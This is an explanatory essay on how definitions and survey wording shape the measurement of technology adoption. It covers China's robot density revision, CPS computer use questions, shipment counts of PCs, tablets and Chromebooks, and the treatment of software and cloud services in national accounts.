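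These rates mostly follow from the 12-year rule and don't measure how fast robots wear out. If installations stayed the same every year, one twelfth of the stock, or 8.3 percent, would disappear each year. If installations grow by 10 percent a year, the rate is only 4.7 percent, because the robots reaching the end of their 12 years were installed when factories bought fewer. A low implied rate is therefore a sign that installations grew quickly in the past.

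### From third place to 22nd

The IFR promotes robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, as a fair way to compare countries of different sizes, and China's government has set a target for it. In the IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), China had a density of 470 in 2023, up from 402 the year before. Only South Korea and Singapore ranked higher, and the United States had a density of 295.

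In April 2026 the IFR put China's robot density at 166 for 2024, citing updated data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. It described this as a 17 percent increase, although 166 is 65 percent lower than the 470 given for 2023 in the previous year's release. The announcement did not include a revised 2023 figure, but the growth rate implies one of about 142 (166 / 1.17).

Dividing the number of robots by the density gives the size of the workforce the IFR used. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, and a density of 470 per 10,000 workers implies 37 million manufacturing workers. For 2024, China Daily (2025) reports the IFR's stock estimate as 2,027,000, and a density of 166 implies 122 million. Chinese factories did not hire 85 million people in a year, so the IFR must have counted the workforce differently.

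The old number, 37 million, seems to have come from a narrow category in the China Statistical Yearbook, which Our World in Data lists as the source of Chinese employment in the IFR's earlier density data. Before the revision, ameliakmichael's blog post *China's Robot Density is Overstated* traced the number to the yearbook's figure for "urban non-private units", which was 35.8 million in 2023. That category leaves out private companies and rural ones. China's economic census for the same year found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people.

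The IFR divided all of China's robots, including those in private companies, by the workers in only some of its companies, and no choice of definition justifies that mismatch. A narrow workforce could be a reasonable denominator if the robots counted were in the same factories. A yearbook series also has the advantage of appearing every year, unlike a census.

The blogger divided the 2023 stock by 105 million employees and got a density of 167, almost exactly the 166 that the IFR later published. The match is partly a coincidence, because the IFR's figure is for 2024, when China had 15 percent more robots, and it implies a workforce of 122 million, which is close to the census total with the self-employed included. If the IFR did include the self-employed, it treated China differently from the United States, where its implied workforce of 12.9 million matches a count of employees on company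 payrolls. Using employees alone would put China at about 193 for 2024, still far below the American figure of 307, so the choice between 166 and 193 matters much less than the original error.

The 17 percent growth, by contrast, is credible. On the new basis, the robot stock grew by 15 percent between 2023 and 2024 and the implied workforce shrank slightly. The old series also grew by 17 percent in its last year, from 402 to 470. It left out roughly the same proportion of workers each year, which inflated its level by a factor of about 3.3 but had little effect on its growth rate.

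The revision also changed the world average, because China has so many of the world's factory workers. I-Connect007's *Global Robotics Race* gives the IFR's average for 2022. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* covers the November 2026 release, which has the 2025 figures. China's 2022 figure comes from the November 2024 release.

| Robot density in IFR releases | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
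|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 402 | 470 | 166 | 193 |
| United States | – | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| South Korea | – | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| World | 151 | 162 | 132 | 152 |

The world had about 4.6 million robots in 2024, so an average of 132 per 10,000 workers implies roughly 350 million workers. Without the roughly 85 million workers that the new Chinese data added, the average would have been about 174, up about 12 from the previous year. The published average instead fell by 30.

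The IFR called the 2025 average of 152 a new peak, although it had published 162 two years earlier. The claim is probably true if every year is measured the same way, but the published averages aren't comparable, even after the Chinese revision. The world average rose by 15 percent between 2024 and 2025, while the number of robots rose by 9 percent and densities in the European Union, North America and Asia rose by 4 to 10 percent. South Korea's figure rose by 21 percent and then fell by 13 percent, although its factories had been installing around 31,000 robots a year since 2019. Steady purchases can't produce swings like that, so most of the movement must come from revised data. Müller warns that employment figures arrive late and that the IFR often has to estimate them and correct them afterwards. Taking a whole series from one edition would be safer than joining figures from successive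 press releases.

The Chinese revision changes a forecast's starting level more than its growth rate. China's density was already 59 percent above America's in 2023 on the old figures. On the new ones, China would catch up around 2030 if both countries kept growing at their 2025 rates, 16 percent for China and 5 percent for the US, but one year's growth is weak evidence for a projection that long. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes Jeff Burnstein, the president of an American automation association, who also expected China to "advance quickly" at its current pace.

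The revision did not change China's robot count. Chinese factories installed 54 percent of the world's new robots in 2024 and 59 percent in 2025. The IFR forecasts annual installations, with 655,000 worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, so its forecast depends on neither the size of China's workforce nor the 12-year rule.

### Robots and jobs

Much of what economists believe about robots and employment rests on the IFR's data. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, studied 17 countries and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, with no significant fall in total employment. Neither study relies on the IFR's density figures for China,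 so the 2026 revision doesn't affect their results.

The definition of a robot affects how to read estimates of robots' effect on employment. Suppose the IFR's count missed a fifth of all robots, in every industry and every year. The true increase in robots would be 1.25 times the recorded one, and the effect of each robot on employment would be 0.16 points instead of 0.2. The estimated effect of all robots together would stay the same, because the larger number and the smaller effect cancel out. But combining the 0.2 figure with a forecast that uses a wider definition of a robot would overstate the job losses.

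Errors that differ between industries are more serious. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no robot counts for individual American districts, so they inferred each district's exposure from its mix of industries and how quickly those industries had adopted robots in Europe. Jurkat and colleagues found that on average 27.9 percent of the robot stock in Western and Northern European countries had no recorded industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo assigned such robots to industries in proportion to the robots whose industry was known. This is a sensible guess, but it could exaggerate the role of car makers, whose purchases the IFR tracks most closely. Another problem is that the figures for the United States before 2011 include Canada and Mexico.

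Graetz and Michaels, among others, have tested the 12-year rule by replacing it with the assumption that 5, 10 or 15 percent of robots drop out of the stock each year. Jurkat and colleagues found that the 5 percent version follows the IFR's series most closely. In the example country, where installations grow by 10 percent a year, these rates give stocks of 733,000, 550,000 and 440,000. All three stocks also grow by 10 percent a year, so a result that depends on proportional growth would hardly change. The check is therefore fairly easy to pass when installations grow steadily. Changing the rate also doesn't test whether the IFR is counting the right machines.

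These stocks also don't adjust for quality. A robot from 2019 counts the same as one from 1993, and a small arm counts the same as a large one. Jurkat and colleagues argue that a measure adjusted for better technology would grow faster than the number of units. Falling prices aren't enough to confirm this, because part of the fall comes from a shift to smaller robots.

Unlike the IFR's totals, surveys of firms can show which companies use robots. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) used a long-running survey of Spanish manufacturers. Firms that adopted robots raised their output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and employed about 10 percent more people, while firms that did not lost jobs. These results are compatible with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that robots reduced employment across whole districts, since adopters can grow at the expense of their competitors.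 However, the Spanish survey records only whether a firm uses robots, not how many.

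## Computers counted as users, households and shipments

Robot makers know how many machines they have sold, but not how many people work with them. The US Census Bureau had the same problem with computers in the early 1980s. *Computer Use in the United States* (Kominski, 1988) explains that some manufacturers estimated their own sales, but nobody had a total for the whole market or knew how many personal computers were in homes and how many were in offices. Even a good count of machines would not show how many people used them, so in October 1984 the Bureau asked people directly.

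Official statisticians have since counted computers by user and by household, while market research firms count shipments. The definition of a computer can determine whether a count rises or falls. In 2013, shipments of personal computers fell by a tenth if tablets were excluded and rose by about 8 percent if they were included.

### One survey, eight rates

The Bureau added its questions to the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that mainly measures employment. Kominski's report gives enough detail to calculate many adoption rates for the same month.

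| Measure, October 1984 | Percent |
|---|---|
| Households with a computer | 8.2 |
| Adults living in a household with a computer | 9.1 |
| Adults using a computer at home | About 5 |
| Adults using a computer anywhere | 18.3 |
| Everyone aged three or over using a computer anywhere | 21.1 |
| Employed adults using a computer at work | 24.6 |
| Students aged 3 to 17 using a computer at school | 28.0 |
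| Children aged 3 to 17 using a computer at home or school | 30.2 |

The Bureau announced in a press release that only half of home computer owners used their computers. It counted 15 million adult owners, although only 7 million households had a computer, because it included every adult who lived with one, including parents who had bought it for a child. Households with school-age children were three times as likely as others to have a computer, and 74 percent of children with one at home used it, compared with 53 percent of adults. Counting the households in which someone used the computer would have shown a much higher rate of use.

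### Direct use at work

For each person with a job, the interviewer asked, "Does [name] directly use a computer at work?" The interviewer had already explained that the questions concerned "direct" or "hands on" use of computers with typewriter-like keyboards. The questions did not cover hand-held computers, or computer games without such a keyboard.

According to Kominski, the Bureau included the word "directly" to discourage yes answers from people who merely benefited from computers, such as a manager who received a printout every day. The question specified no reference period or intensity of use, so a clerk who typed all day and an engineer who used a terminal once a month both counted as users.

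The 24.6 percent rate excludes people whose use was not recorded. The report's tables show about 104 million employed adults, of whom 24.2 million used a computer at work. Counting the missing answers as noes would lower the rate to about 23 percent.

*Computer Use in the United States* (Newburger, 1999) lists further rounds of the survey in 1989, 1993 and 1997. The questionnaire in the Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey, October 1993* (1994) kept the word "directly". It counted personal computers, minicomputers and mainframes, but not calculators, video games or systems without a typewriter-like keyboard. One person could answer for another, and the form recorded whether the information came from the worker, a spouse, a parent or someone else.

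The keyboard rule left out most of the computers built into other equipment. A cashier who worked all day at an electronic till with only number keys did not count as a computer user, even if the till had a processor inside it. Nor did a factory worker who loaded parts into a computer-controlled lathe or worked beside one of the robots in the Japanese and American counts. In 1984 about 39 percent of managers and professionals used a computer at work, compared with about 5 percent of machine operators and labourers. Some of that gap was real, but the rule also excluded the kinds of computer that operators were most likely to work with.

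There is still a good case for the rule. The National Center for Education Statistics sponsored the questions, and schools and employers can teach hands-on use. People can also report more reliably whether they use a keyboard than whether a machine contains a processor. Kominski noted that many people encountered computers only through their results, such as electronic banking. If the survey had counted those people, the rate would have approached 100 percent and been of little use for finding out who was learning to use computers.

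### The change of question in 2001

The share of workers who used a computer rose to 37 percent in 1989, as Tech Monitor reported at the time, and to 47 percent in 1993, according to the working paper *Computers and the Wage Structure*. In September 2001 the share was 53.5 percent, but by then the survey question had changed to "Do you use a computer at your main job?" The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002) gave no figures for earlier years, citing "comparability issues".

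The new question dropped the word "directly", which could have raised the rate by counting a manager who only uses printouts. Asking only about the main job could have lowered it slightly. The 2001 figure also covers workers aged 16 and over, while the 1984 figure starts at 18. Leaving out everyone under 20 would raise the 2001 rate to 55.1 percent, so the difference in age limits accounts for less than 2 points.

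These changes are too small to explain the slowdown in the series. Computer use at work rose by about 2.5 percentage points a year from 1984 to 1993, and by about 0.8 points a year from 1993 to 2001. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) used the same question as in 2001 and reported a rate of 55.5 percent, up from a revised 53.3 percent in 2001. That rise of 1.1 points a year is less than half the pace from 1984 to 1993.

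A forecaster in 1993 could easily have overestimated how many workers would later use a computer. A logistic curve through the 1984 and 1993 rates, with a saturation level of 100 percent, has a growth rate, r, of 0.11. It predicts that 68 percent of workers would use a computer in 2001 and 73 percent in 2003, 15 and 17 points above the actual rates.

The ceiling on measured computer use depends on what counts as use. In 2001, 80 percent of managers and professionals used a computer at work, compared with 19.5 percent of operators, fabricators and laborers. The figure for managers and professionals was the same in 2003. If using a computer means sitting at a keyboard, the share of jobs that involve a desk limits how high the rate can go. Computers could keep spreading through tills, vehicles and production lines without raising the rate much. People who compare the spread of AI with that of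 computers therefore need to check which kind of use each series covers.

The results for separate occupations contain another series break, because the Bureau adopted a new classification of occupations between 2001 and 2003. In the 2003 release, computer use was 26 percent among production, transportation and material moving workers, compared with 19.5 percent among operators, fabricators and laborers in 2001. Most of this apparent 6.5-point jump came from moving occupations between groups. Combining all the manual groups, including farming, construction and repair, gives about 24 percent in 2001 and 26 percent in 2003.

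### Computers, wages and pencils

Economists used the CPS question to study pay as well as adoption. Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, compared the wages of workers who did and did not use a computer in 1984 and 1989. In simplified form, the method fits this equation:

ln(wage) = a + b × C + (effects of education, experience and other traits) + error

C is 1 if a worker directly uses a computer and 0 otherwise, so b estimates the pay gap between users and non-users whose other measured characteristics are the same. Krueger estimated that users earned roughly 10 to 15 percent more.

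Krueger also estimated that the spread of computers accounted for between a third and a half of the rise in the return to education during the 1980s. The reasoning is that educated workers took up computers faster. If the share of graduates who use a computer rises by 20 points more than the share of non-graduates, and using one raises pay by 15 percent, the average pay gap between the two groups widens by about 3 percent (0.2 × 15). The reasoning holds only if using a computer causes the higher pay. If employers gave computers to people who would have earned more anyway, the spread of computers could have left the gap unchanged.

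DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, used three large German surveys that asked workers about many different tools. They found that German computer users earned more than other workers, by a margin very similar to the American one. Using the same method, they also found large pay advantages for people who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils, and for people who sat down at work.

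Handing out pencils would not plausibly raise workers' productivity by 10 percent. Pencil users earn more because they tend to have better-paid kinds of jobs, which the recorded traits don't fully capture. The same could be true of computer users. DiNardo and Pischke concluded that their results "cast some doubt" on the idea that the computer premium reflected higher productivity, which is weaker than saying computers had no effect on wages. *Computers and the Wage Structure* also argues that Krueger's estimates are too high.

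A worker who answered yes to the CPS question used a keyboard and probably had an office job. This does not bias the adoption rate, since 37 percent of workers did use computers in 1989, whatever the reason, but it makes the answer a poor measure of computer skill. Kominski warned in 1988 that high computer use in an occupation did not necessarily mean higher skill or pay. Bank tellers and data-entry workers were among the users, and women were more likely than men to use a computer at work (29 percent against 21 percent).

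The pencil result does not rule out that computers also raise the pay of people who never use one themselves. The manager with the daily printout may make better decisions and earn more as a result, but the survey counts that manager as a non-user. If so, comparing users with non-users misses some of the effect of computers on wages, as well as wrongly attributing other pay differences to computers.

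Spitz-Oener (2007) writes in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* that research on computers and wages largely stopped after the pencil paper. Spitz-Oener reopened the question with a newer wave of the same German data, from when most workers spent a substantial part of the day with a computer. By then, a yes-or-no question about computers had become less informative because most people would answer yes.

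### Households and the smartphone

The household count began in 1984 with the question "Is there a computer in this household?", which followed the same instruction to ignore hand-held computers. The share of households with a computer rose from 8 percent that year to 62 percent in 2003, according to the Benton Institute's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*. infoDOCKET's *New Data Computer and Internet Use in the United States 2016* (2018), which reproduces parts of a Census Bureau report, gives 79 percent for 2015, from the CPS, and 89 percent for 2016. The 2016 figure comes from the American Community Survey (ACS), a different and much larger survey, and includes smartphones.

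The ACS had counted smartphones before 2016, and its own figure for 2015 was about 87 percent. The one-year rise within that survey was therefore only about 2 points, rather than the 10-point difference between the two figures above.

The American Community Survey (ACS) changed its computer categories in 2016. The old form grouped smartphones with other handheld computers and did not name tablets, so a household with a tablet had to guess which category to choose. The new form listed smartphones and tablets separately, alongside desktops and laptops.

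Arcamatech's *Internet Use is Growing* (2018), a technology company's summary of the Census figures, reports that 77 percent of households had a desktop or laptop in 2016. Another 12 percent counted as having a "computer" but had only a smartphone, a tablet or some other device. The ACS figure for desktops and laptops had been about 78 percent the year before, so ownership of conventional computers had stopped growing, and all of the recent growth in households with a "computer" came from devices that the 1984 instructions would have excluded.

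Both counts are defensible. People bank, shop and look up medical information on phones, and leaving phones out would mean counting many connected households as having no computer. But a child with only a phone will struggle to write a long essay, so the 77 percent figure is the better guide for a school deciding whether to set homework online.

The change in the internet questions had a much larger effect. According to the Census Bureau's *New Survey Questions Do a Better Job Capturing Mobile Use* (2018), the reported share of households with mobile broadband rose from 38 percent to 68 percent under the revised questions. The Bureau treated the jump as strong evidence that the old questions had missed many people with a cellular data plan, many of whom had presumably not recognised their phone contract as "mobile broadband".

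A forecaster who took the jump for real growth would have been badly wrong. A logistic curve through 38 and 68 percent, again with a ceiling of 100 percent, rises to 88 percent one year later. But most of the increase had happened gradually over earlier years, and it appeared all at once because the old survey question had failed to record it.

The undercount affected the figure for broadband of any kind much less. That figure was 81 percent in 2016. Mobile service reached 68 percent of households and wired service reached 67 percent, so at least 54 percent had both (68 + 67 - 81). A household with a cable connection that forgot to mention its phone plan still counted as having broadband. The error therefore mattered most for research on people who relied on phones alone, such as those in poorer households.

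The Bureau normally keeps questions the same so that trends stay comparable, but it accepted a break here because it thought the old figures were wrong. According to a Census Bureau (2015) notice, the changes followed cognitive testing, in which researchers ask people how they understand a question. The Census Bureau's *2016 American Community Survey Content Test* describes a form of parallel run, a field test between February and June 2016 that compared revised questions with a control version.

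The Census Bureau's *Comparing Computer and Internet Use Data from 2016 to Previous Years* urges caution in comparing 2016 with earlier years, since many changes may come from the new wording and better measurement. This caution is warranted for mobile broadband, where the break is 30 points. It matters less for the share of households with any computer, which changed by about 2 points, and some of that change was probably real.

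### Shipments, tablets and Chromebooks

Shipment figures measure the flow of new machines, whereas the household surveys measure something closer to the stock of existing ones. The best-known shipment estimates come from three market research firms, Gartner, IDC and Canalys. When Apple released the iPad in 2010, the firms had to decide whether to count it as a personal computer (PC). Gartner and IDC left tablets out of their PC totals, while Canalys included them.

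Gartner, IDC and Canalys nearly agreed on how many conventional PCs shipped in 2011. Gartner estimated about 353 million and IDC about 352 million. Canalys counted 415 million, but 63 million of those were tablets, leaving 352 million. Canalys reported growth of 15 percent, compared with 0.5 percent from Gartner and 1.6 percent from IDC. Without tablets, the Canalys figure would have been about 2 percent.

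| Growth in shipments | Tablets excluded | Tablets included |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.5% (Gartner), 1.6% (IDC) | 15% (Canalys) |
| 2013 | -10% (Gartner and IDC) | About 8% (IDC's PCs and tablets combined) |
| 2020 | 5% (Gartner, also without Chromebooks), 11% (Canalys), 13% (IDC) | 17% (Canalys) |

Whether computer shipments rose or fell in 2013 depends on whether tablets are counted. According to IDC, PC shipments fell from about 350 million to 315 million that year, while tablet shipments rose from 144 million to 217 million, so the combined total grew.

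Which figure is more useful depends on what people did with their tablets. If a family bought an iPad instead of replacing an old laptop, leaving out the iPad makes the family seem to have given up on computers. If the iPad was an extra screen for watching films, including it exaggerates the growth of computing. Shipment data can't distinguish the two cases, but the household surveys help a little. The share of American households with a desktop or laptop stayed near 78 percent between 2013 and 2015, despite the fall in worldwide shipments. This suggests many families kept their old machines longer, although a household that went from three laptops to one would also look unchanged.

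Revisions to earlier estimates can also distort growth rates, so it is safer to take both years from the same edition, as with the robot densities. In January 2012 Gartner put shipments for 2011 at 352.8 million. A year later it put shipments for 2012 at 352.7 million and reported a fall of 3.5 percent, because it had meanwhile revised its estimate for 2011 up to about 365 million. Comparing the original figures from the two press releases would have made the market look flat.

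By 2020 the main dispute was over Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's ChromeOS and rely heavily on web applications. IDC and Canalys counted them as PCs, but Gartner did not. The exclusion mattered because schools bought large numbers of them during the pandemic. Gartner reported that PC shipments grew by about 5 percent in 2020, to 275 million, and that Chromebook shipments grew by more than 80 percent, to nearly 30 million. Including Chromebooks raises PC growth to about 9 percent.

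Chromebooks therefore explain about half of the gap between Gartner's 5 percent and IDC's 13 percent. The rest must come from other differences in coverage and estimation. The firms also disagreed about tablets with detachable keyboards, such as Microsoft's Surface, which Gartner counted as a PC and IDC counted as a tablet.

Counting Chromebooks separately made some sense for a firm whose customers sold Windows machines and needed to know the size of that market, but less sense for measuring how many people were getting computers. Pupils type on Chromebooks much as they do on other laptops, and Chromebooks would have counted as computers even under the keyboard rule of 1984.

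### The forecast that tablets would overtake PCs

In September 2013, IDC forecast that tablets would outsell PCs in the last quarter of that year, and over a full year by 2015. This was reasonable, since tablet shipments were up by about half in a year and PC shipments were down by a tenth. Canalys made a bolder forecast in November 2013, predicting that vendors would ship 285 million tablets in 2014, almost as many as all other PCs combined.

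The forecast for the end of 2013 was close, as IDC later counted shipments of 77 million tablets and 82 million PCs in the last quarter. The forecast for 2015 was less accurate. Tablet shipments fell from about 230 million in 2014 to 207 million in 2015, and PC shipments also fell by about 10 percent, to 276 million.

Changing the definition of a tablet would not have made this forecast correct. IDC's tablet total already included machines with detachable keyboards, and counting them as PCs would have widened the gap. The forecasters had extrapolated from shipments in years when most buyers were getting their first tablet. After that, sales depended on how often people replaced their tablets, which they did less often than the industry had expected. Larger phones also replaced tablets for some uses. The number of tablets in use could have risen even as shipments fell, so the forecast's failure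 to predict sales doesn't show that people had abandoned the device.

The boom of 2020 is better supported, since shipments grew under every definition, though by anything from 5 to 17 percent. The slowdown in computer use at work after 1993 also holds despite the changes in wording and age limits. The decline of 2013 is real for conventional PCs but disappears when tablets are included. The 30-point jump in mobile broadband is the least reliable trend, because most of it came from a change in the question. All these counts missed the growth of computers inside other machines. A new till or computer-controlled lathe added nothing to PC shipments or household ownership, and under the keyboard rule, operating one did not count as computer use.

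## Software in the national accounts

National accounts are the system statisticians use to add up an economy's production, and their best-known total is gross domestic product (GDP). They record spending rather than users, so they give some information about how intensively a technology is used, which most adoption rates lack. But how much a business's software purchase adds to GDP depends on how the accounts classify it. Until 1999, the US accounts counted software as investment only if it came with a piece of equipment. The counts of computers in homes and offices had the opposite gap, because they missed the computers inside other machines.

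### Running cost or investment

National accounts divide what businesses buy into intermediate consumption and investment. Intermediate consumption covers what a business uses up in making its products, such as a bakery's flour. Investment covers things it uses for years, such as an oven. A business's value added is the value of what it produces minus its intermediate consumption, and GDP is the sum of all producers' value added.

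Suppose a bakery sells bread worth 1,000 to households and buys software for 100 from another business. For simplicity, this example leaves out flour and everything else the two businesses buy.

| | Software as a running cost | Software as an investment |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery's value added | 900 | 1,000 |
| Software company's value added | 100 | 100 |
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The bakery does the same things in both columns, but GDP is 10 percent higher in the second. GDP growth is also higher in the second column if software spending grows faster than everything else. If bread sales rise by 3 percent the next year and software spending by 20 percent, GDP grows by 3 percent in the first column and 4.5 percent in the second.

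GDP is "gross" because it doesn't subtract depreciation, the value that equipment and software lose as they wear out or age, while net domestic product does. If the software lasts five years and loses 20 in value each year, net product in the second column is 1,080 in the first year. If the bakery keeps spending 100 a year, depreciation reaches 100 by the fifth year. GDP is still 1,100 then, but net product has fallen to 1,000, the same as if software were treated as a running cost.

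The 1993 edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international rulebook, treats software as an asset if a business expects to use it in production for more than a year. *Towards More Harmonised Estimates of Investment in Software* (Ahmad, 2004) reports that treating software this way added about 1 percent to GDP in most member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich economies.

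### The American revision of 1999

The old American rule worked fairly well while most software came with the computer. The St. Louis Fed (1999) explains that once personal computers spread, businesses bought more software separately, and those purchases counted as running costs. A word processor therefore added to GDP if it came installed on a new computer, but not if a business bought the same program separately.

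In October 1999 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, began counting three types of software as investment. Packaged software is a standard product, such as a spreadsheet program. Custom software is a program that an outside supplier writes or adapts for one customer. Own-account software is software that an organisation's employees write for its own use. The BEA continued to treat repairs to existing programs, including fixes for the year 2000 bug, as running costs.

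BEA's *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* (2000) puts total software investment in 1998 at $159 billion, a little under 2 percent of GDP. Packaged software made up 26 percent of this total, custom software 40 percent and own-account software 34 percent. Counting software as investment added somewhat less than $159 billion to GDP, because government spending on software was already included as government consumption.

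Software accounted for 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points of annual real GDP growth between 1989 and 1998. IndustryWeek had predicted that counting software as investment would add about half a point a year. In a talk published in the National Research Council's *Software, Growth, and the Future of the U.S. Economy* (2006), David Wasshausen of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) said the difference probably came from prices. Statisticians calculate real investment by dividing spending by a price index. BEA's software index rose by about 1 percent, while its index for computer hardware fell by about 17 percent a year. If spending grows by 12 percent, real investment grows by 11 percent with the software index and by 35 percent with the hardware index.

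BEA recalculated its accounts back to 1959, so the revision left no break in the series in 1999. The faster growth in the new series was real, because businesses had been buying more software and the old accounts had left most of it out. A false jump would appear only if someone compared a GDP figure published before the revision with one published after it.

### Estimating software from programmers' pay

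Own-account software has no price because nobody sells it. BEA therefore estimates what it cost to make:

own-account investment = number of programmers × share of their time spent on new software × pay × allowance for other costs

Suppose an insurance company employs ten programmers, who each cost $50,000 in pay and benefits and spend half their time on new software. The labor cost of the new software is $250,000. Other costs, such as rent and electricity, average slightly more than half of the total in estimates by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), so the company's investment in software would be a little over $500,000. BEA leaves out some programmers in industries that write software for sale, to avoid counting the same work twice.

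The least certain number is the share of programmers' time that counts as investment. A 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm reported how 487 organisations divided their programming work, and BEA calculated from it that the share was 62 percent. But Boehm's data came from the mainframe era, and BEA had anecdotal evidence that programmers were now spending less of their time on new software. It settled on 50 percent, an estimate it described as "plausible-but-arbitrary". Using 62 percent would have made own-account software 24 percent higher and added about $13 billion to software investment in 1998.

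If the true share is constant, the choice between 50 and 62 percent does not affect the measured growth of own-account software, just as a constant undercount does not affect the measured growth of an adoption rate. If the true share was falling, as BEA suspected, a fixed 50 percent overstated growth. BEA had no direct estimate for 1997 and 1998, so it assumed that businesses' in-house software had grown in line with their spending on computers. Any boom in computer purchases therefore raised the estimates for those years, whether or not businesses were writing more software.

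The estimate also depends on who counts as a programmer. ESCoE's *How Important is Software in the Post-COVID Economy?* compares two British estimates. The official one uses a survey whose respondents write job titles on paper forms, and the other uses a survey in which interviewers classify the jobs. The two matched closely from 2002 to 2019 but diverged in 2020, when the official estimate stayed roughly flat. Interviewers know more about each job, so their classification may be more accurate, but GDP is calculated with the official figure.

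### The same software in different countries

By 2001 most rich countries had accepted that software was an investment, but they disagreed about how much of it to count. The OECD and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, set up parallel task forces to find out why. The *Report of the OECD Task Force on Software Measurement* (Lequiller, Ahmad and colleagues, 2002) found that for every 100 that businesses spent on similar software services, the United States recorded 100 as investment and France recorded 50. Relative to GDP, Britain's software industry was 50 percent larger than Denmark's, but its measured software investment was less than a third as large.

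Dirk Pilat of the OECD told the National Research Council's symposium that, at the extremes, Britain treated about 4 percent of its total supply of computer services as investment, while Spain and Greece treated 65 to 70 percent as investment. Computer services include consulting, some of which should not count as investment, so the right share is below 100 percent. But the mix of services could not plausibly differ enough between countries to justify that range.

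Much of the difference came from whom the statisticians asked. Businesses are cautious about recording software as an asset, partly because tax rules usually let them deduct the whole cost at once. Even companies with valuable programs of their own, such as Microsoft, rarely did so. Countries that asked buyers how much they had invested therefore got lower figures than countries that started from software companies' sales and worked out how much had gone to businesses. The National Research Council volume reports that when BEA surveyed buyers, its estimate of purchased software was about a tenth of the one based on sales.

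Pilat also showed that if every country treated 40 percent of its computer services as investment, Britain's GDP would rise a lot, France's and Italy's would change substantially, and a few countries' would fall. If two countries each spent 3 percent of GDP on computer services, and one used the British share while the other used 67 percent, the second would report higher GDP.

| | Low share (4%) | High share (67%) |
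|---|---|---|
| Software investment now, percent of GDP | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| With a common share of 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Approximate change in GDP | +1.1% | –0.8% |

These numbers fit the task force's finding that a common method could revise some countries' GDP by more than 1 percent. Japan had a separate problem, since its accounts left out own-account software. Including it would have added about 0.6 percent of GDP, although Pilat called such estimates "very rough". All the changes together would have affected the level of GDP most in Britain, France and Japan. Growth rates would have changed less. Britain's cumulative growth in the late 1990s, for example, would have been only slightly higher.

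Prices were a bigger problem for comparisons of growth, and the task force did much less about them. Between 1995 and 2000, official software prices rose by 30 percent in Sweden and fell by 25 percent in Australia. If software spending had doubled in both countries, real investment would have grown by 54 percent in Sweden and 167 percent in Australia. Businesses in both countries could buy many of the same programs, though actual prices may have differed a little.

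The estimate based on sales is a better measure of how much software an economy uses than the low European figures, which rely on companies' own accounts. Companies write their accounts for investors and tax offices, and have good reasons to leave out software that they will use for years. But the usual European method kept the national accounts consistent with companies' accounts, and kept European countries comparable with one another, as Lequiller (2001) points out in *The new economy and the measurement of GDP growth*. A figure that a company has already recorded is also easier to collect and check than one that a statistician has to impute.

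Lequiller also suggested comparing net domestic product, which reduced the gap between French and American growth in 1999 by half a point. As in the bakery example, subtracting depreciation removes much of the difference between the two treatments. But statisticians then need to know how long software lasts, and BEA's assumptions of three years for packaged programs and five for the rest are approximate too.

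One of the task force's most contentious questions was how to classify software licences that a company renews every year. Because each licence lasts only a year, it would count as a running cost. But most companies intend to keep using the program, and the task force did not want measured investment to depend on whether they paid at once or in instalments. It recommended counting licences of any length as investment if the buyer intended to use the software for more than a year. Lequiller and colleagues mentioned in passing that software intended for less than a year's use would be a running cost, and that such licences might become significant if companies began to sell software over the internet on a "pay per use" basis.

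### Cloud services

Cloud providers sell computing, data storage and software over a network, usually charging for the amount used. *Measurement of Cloud Computing in National Accounts* (Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, 2023) explains that businesses' purchases of these services almost always count as intermediate consumption. A company that replaces its own servers with a cloud service therefore moves that spending from investment to running costs, although its staff may not notice any difference.

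The provider's servers still count as investment, but the provider needs fewer of them. According to the working group, cloud servers often have twice the utilisation rate of conventionally managed ones. Suppose 100 firms spend 10 each per year on servers, a total of 1,000. If a cloud provider does the same work with half as many machines, investment falls to 500. If the firms then increase their computing by half, the provider spends 750. Measured investment has then fallen by 25 percent even though use has risen by 50 percent.

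Investment has also moved between industries. In the United States, the stock of computer hardware in the industry group that contains cloud providers grew by 25 percent a year over the decade to 2019, compared with an average of 2.3 percent in all other groups. An economist who measured each industry's adoption of computing by its hardware would conclude that adoption had nearly stopped in most of the economy.

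Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, tried to explain why official statistics showed weak investment in computing equipment while cloud companies were spending heavily on it. They collected prices from Amazon Web Services, the largest provider, and found that its basic computing service became about 7 percent cheaper each year from 2009 to 2016, and its storage about 17 percent cheaper. Use of the cloud was growing very fast, so weak demand could not explain the investment figures.

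One possible reason was higher utilisation, which would mean that the economy needed less equipment. The other was that the accounts did not fully count as investment the many servers that cloud providers design and assemble themselves, which are the hardware equivalent of own-account software. Byrne and colleagues roughly estimated that including these servers would have raised annual growth in spending on computing equipment by a little over 2 percentage points between 2007 and 2015, and GDP in 2015 by $117 billion, or about 0.6 percent.

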